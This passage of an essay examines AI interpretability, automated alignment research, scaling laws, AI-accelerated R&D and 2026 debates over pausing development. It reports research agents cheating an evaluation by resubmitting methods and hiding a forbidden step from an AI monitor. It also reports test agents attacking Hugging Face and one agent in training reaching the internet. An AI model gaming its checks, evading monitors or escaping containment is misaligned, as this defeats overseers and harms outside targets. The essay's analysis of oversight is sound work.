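| Planted flaws found by auditors | Several teams succeeded | Flaws that nobody planted |

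The share of a model's features that researchers have found depends on an uncertain total. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million features found are at most 3% of them. But the billion is a guess, and it assumes that models represent many more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. If Cammarata is right that researchers overestimated superposition, the total could be far lower and the share far higher, even though researchers would understand the model no better.

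Audit exercises come closest to what Amodei's scanner is supposed to do. He describes one in which a "red team" planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The organisers can check the teams' answers because they planted the flaw, but a planted flaw may be easier to spot. The blue teams also knew that the model had a flaw, whereas auditors of a new model don't know whether it has one. The teams could use other methods too, so a success may owe little to the interpretability tools.

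To estimate how many flaws they have missed, auditors could use a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 real flaws in a model, and a second team, working separately, finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team caught 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of the flaws, and its 15 suggest a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves an estimated 5 that both missed. However, both teams may use the same tools and miss the same things. The estimate leaves out flaws that neither team could detect, so the true total could be much higher than 30.

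*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) suggests ways to evaluate explanations from the user's side, such as measuring how well an explanation matches the way the user reasons about the subject. This makes sense for a doctor who has to act on the explanation, but used alone it would give high scores to inaccurate explanations that fit the user's reasoning. For example, Claude's explanation that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 fit the way people do sums almost perfectly but didn't describe the computation that produced the answer.

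Another approach is to look for milestones instead of percentages. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an unnamed researcher at a leading AI company lists three stages at which people would lose understanding. In one, people would be unable to understand how a model works at all. In another, the model would stop reasoning in readable text. In the final stage, it would do things so far beyond people that they couldn't follow even its best explanation, just as a ten-year-old couldn't follow an explanation of a language model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, which is a step towards the loss of readable reasoning. Nothing so far clearly belongs to the final stage. Mathematicians have struggled with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, but the model wasn't trying its best to explain the proof, and some expect a good rewrite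 to help.

The tools are catching up in one simple sense, because researchers can now study a leading model while it is still new. In 2023 they were explaining the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a long-outdated model from 2019. In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Opus 4.6 in cases from its pre-release audit. But researchers still can't say how a leading model does most of what it does, and the amount left to explain has grown. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model needs some 20 times as many neurons for each token as the smallest.

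On this evidence, the gap between what AI can do and how well people understand it has probably widened, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Capability scores rose several-fold within a year, until the tests could no longer register further gains. The largest rise in a score for understanding, which was for GPT-2 XL's neurons, came partly from an easier test.

### Giving the work to AI

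The gap could still close, because AI systems can help with interpretability research. Working out what each of Claude 3 Sonnet's 30 million features means would take one person about 2,500 working years at ten minutes per feature. Amodei describes how Anthropic had an AI system write the labels instead. Since then, Tigges and colleagues have had agents run experiments on individual neurons. If each new generation of models also does this work better, advances in AI would help to narrow the gap as well as widen it.

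In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents whole research projects. They took ten known faults, such as deception or giving in to a user's false belief, and chose a small open model for each. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could build on each other's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

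The score was designed to make cheating hard. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

so a model that rose from 60% to 80% had closed half the gap. They then took the geometric mean of the shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.1 on another, the ordinary average would be 0.5 but the geometric mean is only 0.3, and no progress on any one benchmark brings the whole score to zero. An agent therefore gained little by improving on one test and neglecting the others. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on larger models.

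They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of that many noisy scores is partly due to luck. The costs are more informative, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher. At those prices a laboratory could try many more ideas than it does now.

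So automated researchers can already do useful safety work, but this work did not require anyone, human or machine, to find out why a model deceived people. The agents changed the training, and benchmarks showed whether the behaviour had improved, much as a trial can show that metformin lowers blood sugar without explaining how. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because tests for them already existed. There is usually no such test for an explanation of a network's inner workings, so a wrong explanation may get as much credit as a right one. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement fails to catch their errors.

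### An opaque explainer

If an AI system explains a network and people can't check the explanation, they have two black boxes instead of one. They have to trust that the explainer is competent and isn't misleading them.

People don't necessarily have to understand an AI system that explains a network, though. Mathematicians can accept a proof from a model whose inner workings they can't read, because Lean checks the steps. An explanation of a network can't be checked like a proof, but people can test predictions based on it. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long nested lists would fool a small model, and the prediction would have been equally good evidence if an AI system had made it. This kind of check works well for a narrow claim about one circuit. But if an AI system reports that a model has no tendency to deceive anybody, the only prediction to test is that the model won't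 do so, which is very hard to confirm.

People may also be unable to read explanations fast enough, even if the explanations are accurate. Someone who read one feature label a second, for eight hours every day, would need almost three years to read 30 million of them, and by then the company would have replaced the model. This is the problem Wiener described. An AI system could pick out the labels that matter, but then people would depend on its judgement of what matters.

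Chen and colleagues tried to keep their agents' work readable. Before training a model, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the results. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. A person can therefore look up what an agent tried and why. But the agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so monitors did the everyday checking. The monitor that approved the code ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents.

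Two copies of one model are likely to have similar blind spots. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4%, or about 38, in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid a forbidden step to get it past the review. Nobody knows how many cheats went undetected. If the monitoring caught nine in ten, there were about 42 in all, but if it caught only half, there were about 76. People could estimate the detection rate by planting cheats of their own and counting how many the monitors report, but this would test only the kinds of cheating they had thought of, and an agent might come up with another.

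## Does building without understanding speed progress up or slow it down?

The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment made faulty models behave better without finding out what was wrong inside them. Human engineers mostly work the same way. They change the data, the design or the training settings, measure the result and keep whatever helps. This saves them from solving each problem by hand, but gives them no theory for choosing what to try next.

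### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument that human insight can be a poor use of researchers' effort is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He argues that researchers plan as if they will always have today's computers. On a fixed computer, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and a few years later a general method that uses far more of it overtakes the carefully designed one.

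In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech-recognition competition. Some entrants programmed in what they knew about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and lost to entrants using statistical methods that did much more calculation. Vision researchers later replaced hand-made detectors for edges and simple solids with neural networks like AlexNet.

This history is weaker evidence for black boxes than people sometimes think. Deep Blue won the 1997 chess match, one of Sutton's main cases, largely through massive search, and engineers could read its evaluation function. A program can therefore win by computation without being a black box. Opacity comes with learning, the other method Sutton recommends. He also grants that modern vision networks have some human knowledge built in, such as convolution, which makes a network check every part of a picture for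 the same pattern. On tables with a few meaningful columns, such as the court records Rudin used, black boxes brought little or no gain.

### Scaling laws

Sutton did not say how much a given amount of extra computation would help. Researchers now estimate this with scaling laws, which are formulas they fit to a series of training runs and then extrapolate to larger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the most influential in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

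loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / D⁰·²⁸

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over a large amount of text.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |

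The analysis implied that a model a quarter the size of Gopher, which DeepMind had already trained, would do better for about the same computation if it were trained on far more text. DeepMind trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. The formula's exact constants are less certain than they appear. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024, using data they reconstructed from the paper's figures, and got noticeably different values.

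The formula is useful even though it doesn't describe what happens inside the network. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Companies can therefore commit money to a model before anyone knows how it will work. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* links such extrapolations to the companies' heavy spending on chips, and notes that total AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

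### What thermodynamics added to the steam engine

Engineers have made progress for long periods without a theory before. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and James Watt greatly improved on it in the 1760s. From 1811, mine owners in Cornwall published monthly figures for how much water each engine lifted per bushel of coal. Engineers copied the best designs, and the average amount lifted per bushel roughly tripled by the early 1840s. Little of this improvement came from Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which he published in 1824 and which attracted little notice at first.

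Carnot's theory, as later physicists restated it, puts a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

maximum share = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100 °C and releases it at 40 °C cannot exceed 1 − 313/373, or about 16%. With steam at 180 °C the limit is about 31%. This told engineers that hotter steam was worth the trouble. It also told them that they could not beat the limit by replacing steam with air or alcohol, as several inventors had hoped. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory to design a new kind of engine. He had to drop parts of his original plan, but his 1897 engine turned about 26% of the fuel's energy into work, well above the steam engines of the day.

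Scaling laws are closer to the Cornish coal figures than to Carnot's limit, which holds for every possible heat engine. Hoffmann's formula has a minimum loss of 1.69, however many weights or however much data a model has, but that number comes from fitting a curve to experiments on one kind of text. Nobody has a result for AI comparable to Carnot's that would rule out whole families of designs or point to a new one.

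### Abilities that appear suddenly

Scaling laws predict average error, which can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic such as three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion weights, when scores rose sharply.

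Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets credit only if all ten are right:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

When a test is scored all-or-nothing, a model that is improving steadily can seem to learn nothing for a long time and then improve suddenly. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scores, both all-or-nothing. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh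 score.

This explains many of the jumps, but people often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so a jump in usefulness can be real even if the skill behind it grew gradually. Du and colleagues (2024) also found jumps that remain under a continuous score. When they plotted abilities against loss instead of model size, some abilities stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level.

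Forecasting has improved somewhat. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But larger models had been doing worse on another test, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, and GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed that trend. Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models further on a given task, which made the ability appear earlier and let them predict whether it would emerge in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so this method gives about a year's warning at most.

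Knowing the mechanism would presumably help, but Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump in performance of their modular-addition network only after they worked out how the trained network performed the addition.

People discover some of a model's abilities only after it goes on sale. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions they gave an existing version of GPT-3, and its accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7% without any change to its weights. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that many such techniques improve results on relevant tests as much as training with five times the computation would. Opacity therefore leaves companies some improvements to find at little expense after release, but it also means they release models without knowing all that the models can do.

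### Faults that nobody can trace

Engineers can often work around a fault with much less effort than it would take to understand it. While Google was training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, the loss jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers went back to a version saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data, after which training continued normally. When they trained on the same data from a different saved version, the loss did not jump. Their 2022 report therefore attributed the jumps to the combination of particular data and particular weights. This explains little, but the engineers still finished the model.

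Trial and error nevertheless uses a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. A good theory of training would presumably reduce that 90%, but nobody knows by how much, since well-understood fields run experiments too.

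There is less evidence on whether opacity stops people from using AI, and that evidence is mixed. Caruana's team rejected its most accurate pneumonia model partly because it was opaque. American law requires lenders to give people specific reasons for refusing credit, and in 2022 the consumer finance regulator told lenders they could not use models too complex for them to identify those reasons. But many firms apparently worry about opacity and deploy AI anyway. In a 2024 McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents named explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, and only 17% said they were working to reduce it.

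The clearest recent case of poor understanding slowing a leading company is OpenAI's decision in July to lock away the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, along with the models derived from it. OpenAI could not repair them, so it gave up models it had paid to train. Its later pauses are weaker evidence, because tighter containment alone might have prevented them.

Checking also takes time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the main constraint on software at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If writing code takes 80% of the time and review takes 20%, making the writing ten times faster makes the whole process 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast, and even instant writing would make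 it only five times as fast. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Some of that delay would remain even if people understood the models perfectly, because they would still have to decide what they want done.

### AI that works on AI

An AI system has no description of what its own weights do. Claude Opus 4.1 usually failed to name a concept that researchers had planted in its activations, a far easier task than identifying which of its billions of weights to change. People can already make small edits by hand. In 2022, for example, Meng and colleagues changed a few weights so that a language model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But nobody knows which edits would make a model better at research. An AI system can still help build a better successor the way people do, by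 writing training code, preparing data and running experiments.

Anthropic announced in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" is the fourth of five levels of automation, at which the model does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at this level or the one below, where AI does large pieces under close direction. No area has reached the top level, full autonomy. Anthropic rated itself using its own models, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* notes that it worked from internal records such as Slack messages. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

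METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the speed of its AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It adds that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

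Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

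### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without setting off a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding staff and chips. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. They estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research staff and computing power also roughly tripled. For that pace to continue without more staff or chips, each threefold gain in efficiency would have to triple the research effort by itself.

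They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points. If each point made research 15% more productive, seven points would multiply the effort by 1.15⁷, or about 2.7, which is roughly enough. By this standard, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

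Based on the available figures, the gain appears to be below the threshold. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Recent Claude models score 16 points above the one available in February 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, seven points multiply the effort by only 1.8, so the feedback speeds up progress but does not sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If so, the true value is even further below the threshold.

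However, the gain per point is probably rising. Staff have since told METR that the best internal model makes them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5. If these reports are accurate, the gain per point would pass the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about five points above Mythos 5. But people's estimates of their own productivity are a poor guide to the pace of research as a whole, and when staff gave the 12-fold estimate, Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its numbers "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

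Opacity probably weakens this feedback. Nobody can work out from the weights what a change will do, so a model's idea for improving its successor has to be tested in a trial run, which takes chips and time. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments among the likely bottlenecks. The easiest gains may also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explores this possibility by comparing an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. Several observers mentioned in the paper think agents have so far made only the easiest improvements.

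### Does interpretability speed up capabilities?

If opacity slows AI research, better interpretability could speed it up, including the parts that safety researchers would prefer to slow down. There is some evidence that interpretability does speed up research. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what the neurons in a copy of AlexNet responded to. They saw that the first layer was missing certain patterns and that the second contained distortions because the network sampled the image too coarsely. When they gave the network smaller filters and moved them across the image in smaller steps, the share of images for which its first five guesses were all wrong fell from about 18% to 16.5%.

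In a more recent case, engineers tried to save memory on long texts by having language models discard the oldest tokens, but the output became much worse. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues found that the models give a lot of attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. Keeping four of them let existing models process up to four million tokens. OpenAI built a learned version of this idea into its open gpt-oss models in 2025.

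Goodfire offers further examples. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two of its leaders, describes work that separated the weights a model uses to recite memorised text from those it uses for more general reasoning. Removing the first kind improved performance on some reasoning tasks, but the underlying research found that arithmetic and the recall of facts got worse. Goodfire's use of a probe to reduce false statements is harder to classify, because a model that makes fewer of them is both safer and easier to sell.

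These gains are small compared with those from other sources. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and one researcher they cite attributes most progress of this kind to better data. Interpretability may contribute more in future. Tom McGrath of Goodfire points out that models seem to represent the days of the week as positions on a rough circle. A developer who understood that structure could change how a model handles all seven days at once, instead of correcting each day separately as it appears in the training data. If this worked for many subjects, which Goodfire has not yet shown, models could learn from far fewer examples.

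## Should development wait for understanding?

Interpretability tools may help companies build more capable models as well as safer ones, so more research on them would not necessarily narrow the gap between what AI can do and what people understand of it. Developers could also narrow the gap by slowing or stopping development. Most people on every side of this dispute accept that nobody can fully explain today's models, but they disagree about how dangerous that is and whether anyone could enforce a delay.

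### Stopping

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants governments to agree by treaty to halt the development of more capable AI. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training rewards a system for what it does, so developers cannot choose the goals it acquires or read them in the weights afterwards. Slightly wrong goals do limited harm while people can still correct the system, but a system far more capable than people could resist correction, and its developers would not get a second attempt.

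Yudkowsky doubts that better tools for reading models would be enough. He pointed out in 2022 that if people looked inside a model and found a plan to kill everyone, they still wouldn't know how to train a stronger model without such a plan. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in July, when it knew what its research model had done but could not repair the model.

A treaty that MIRI researchers drafted in 2025 would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and would have inspectors track specialised chips. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

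Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The worry about authoritarian states is a strong reason against one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a treaty that also binds China, the kind MIRI wants. Such a treaty depends on governments signing it and on inspectors finding hidden chips. The promise to stop is also weaker than it sounds, because a company that can't read its model's goals may not find out in time that it should stop.

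A halt until people *understand* AI would also have no clear end, because there is no agreed measure of understanding for governments to apply. MIRI's supporters can reply that developers should therefore bear the burden of proof, by proposing a standard and then meeting it.

### Buying time

In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei argued that if export controls on chips kept democracies a year or two ahead of China, they could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before they built the most powerful systems. He also wanted companies to be required to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability when they test models. In September 2026 he went further and called for the industry to slow down enough to gain an extra year or two.

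He forecasts that powerful AI will arrive at least three years before a reliable scan for models, so two more years would be enough only if the research went faster than he expects. That is possible if AI systems do much of the research.

On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress adopt five rules. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, not only of releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would get the same access as employees. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

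Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months. The waiting period would keep each model out of AI research for a third to a half of its time as the company's newest. Research would slow by less than that, because the company could keep using the previous model. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, or about 8% of the six months.

Anthropic has also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The stated purpose is to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. InfoCom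 reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and over 100 more will follow. Some of this work may involve interpretability, but a company can delay training for safety reasons without doing much to understand how its models work.

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want the means to slow down later and did not call for a change of pace now.

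They turned to governments partly because it is hard for any laboratory to slow down alone, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the game theory puzzle in its title. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rival, and the danger from the rival's models remains. Each therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that neither raced. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed models without an agreement, so companies can sometimes resist the pressure to race. But OpenAI complains that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state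 AI safety laws urged the companies to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing development.

Hours after Amodei published his five rules, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became far more capable than people can understand. Before its model passed a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve. The proposal comes closer than Amodei's rules to making development wait for understanding, although people can monitor a model without being able to explain it.

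OpenAI would set the limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, from the scaling formula in the previous section, corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, meaning that its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. But perplexity depends on how a company splits text into tokens. If a rival split the same text into twice as many tokens and predicted the whole text equally well, its perplexity would be the square root of 7, about 2.6. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and that it doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model considerably more capable without getting any closer to the limit.

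### Testing and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton would not make development wait. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, which would give people time to find and fix problems. They also think keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile. They would rather restrict what AI systems have permission to do, monitor them, and make likely targets harder to harm.

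A model asked to write a persuasive email often cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. An email provider can check where the message came from and where its links lead, whether a person or a model wrote it, and nobody has to read the model's weights to do this.

Liability also gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring them to explain how their systems work. Opacity can make it hard for an injured person to prove that a product was defective. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, partly addresses this problem. It lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Liability is a poor safeguard against a catastrophe because no company could pay for the damage.

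The Hugging Face attack challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view because the agents were still in testing, and the slow spread of AI through the economy can't protect people from a model that does damage before its release. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the agents got out through flaws in ordinary software, and that Hugging Face showed the kind of resilience they recommend when it detected the attack and cancelled the stolen keys without knowing whose model was responsible. But the agency in charge of Australia's Medicare portal noticed nothing for nearly three months, so some other targets are less prepared.

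### Keeping up the pace

Donald Trump opposes strict rules because he thinks they could slow American progress and let China catch up. In September Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Amodei answers the argument about China by proposing to combine rules at home with tighter controls abroad. He wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres from there, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. If the controls worked, American companies could slow down and keep their lead, but Trump's objection would be much stronger if they failed. That objection also assumes that whoever builds the most capable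 AI first will be able to control it, which advocates of delay doubt.

The Trump administration has already held models back. Fortune reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a proposed law requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The dispute in Washington is therefore partly about whether written rules should govern a power that officials already use.

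Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can delay a model voluntarily, and companies have commercial reasons not to release a dangerous one. But a company has to notice the danger first. In early July, OpenAI was still testing the agents that were about to attack Hugging Face because the people in charge did not know what those agents were doing.

### What lenders and developers must explain

The EU's AI Act contains two duties that people often describe as a right to an explanation. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers or sort job applicants, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 lets people significantly affected by such a system's output ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.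 That organisation may have bought the system and have no access to the weights.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules. Article 86 relies on the same definition of high risk, so it will probably help few people before those dates.

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this duty to black-box models and stated that a lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defence. The Bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, on which it was based, still requires specific reasons.

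Even in 2022, lenders did not have to explain how or why a factor had counted against an applicant. They had to name the principal reasons for a refusal, such as the age of the applicant's car. They could use a separate method such as SHAP to find those reasons, provided they could check that the results were accurate. The CFPB warned that this check might be impossible for less interpretable models.

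European data protection law goes somewhat further, because it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check, and she asked how the check had worked. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, since she could not be expected to understand it, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.

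An explanation of that last kind can be correct without describing the mechanism at all. It would be the same for the counting network and the comparing network, just as the SHAP scores in the fourth section are.

An annex to the AI Act comes closest to demanding an explanation of the mechanism. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' design, including "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". In machine learning, "parameters" usually means weights and biases, and no developer could describe what billions of them do. Regulators presumably don't read the requirement that way, and "as applicable" gives developers plenty of discretion.

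New American laws seem more likely to require tests of AI models than explanations of how they work. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which could revive stalled legislation. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the Anthropic CEO's proposals have had a chilly reception outside the company.

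### What delayed models in 2026

Companies stopped or postponed work on their leading models several times in 2026, even though no law required them to explain those models first.

| When | What stopped or waited | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's use of frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for release, and its largest planned run | The attack, and signs that GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking ability |
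| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, for 11 days | An agent in training reached the internet |
| Autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI needed more time to meet its safety standards |
| November to January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it needed time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also wanted more evidence of alignment before it began the largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for its results. That run started on 28 August.

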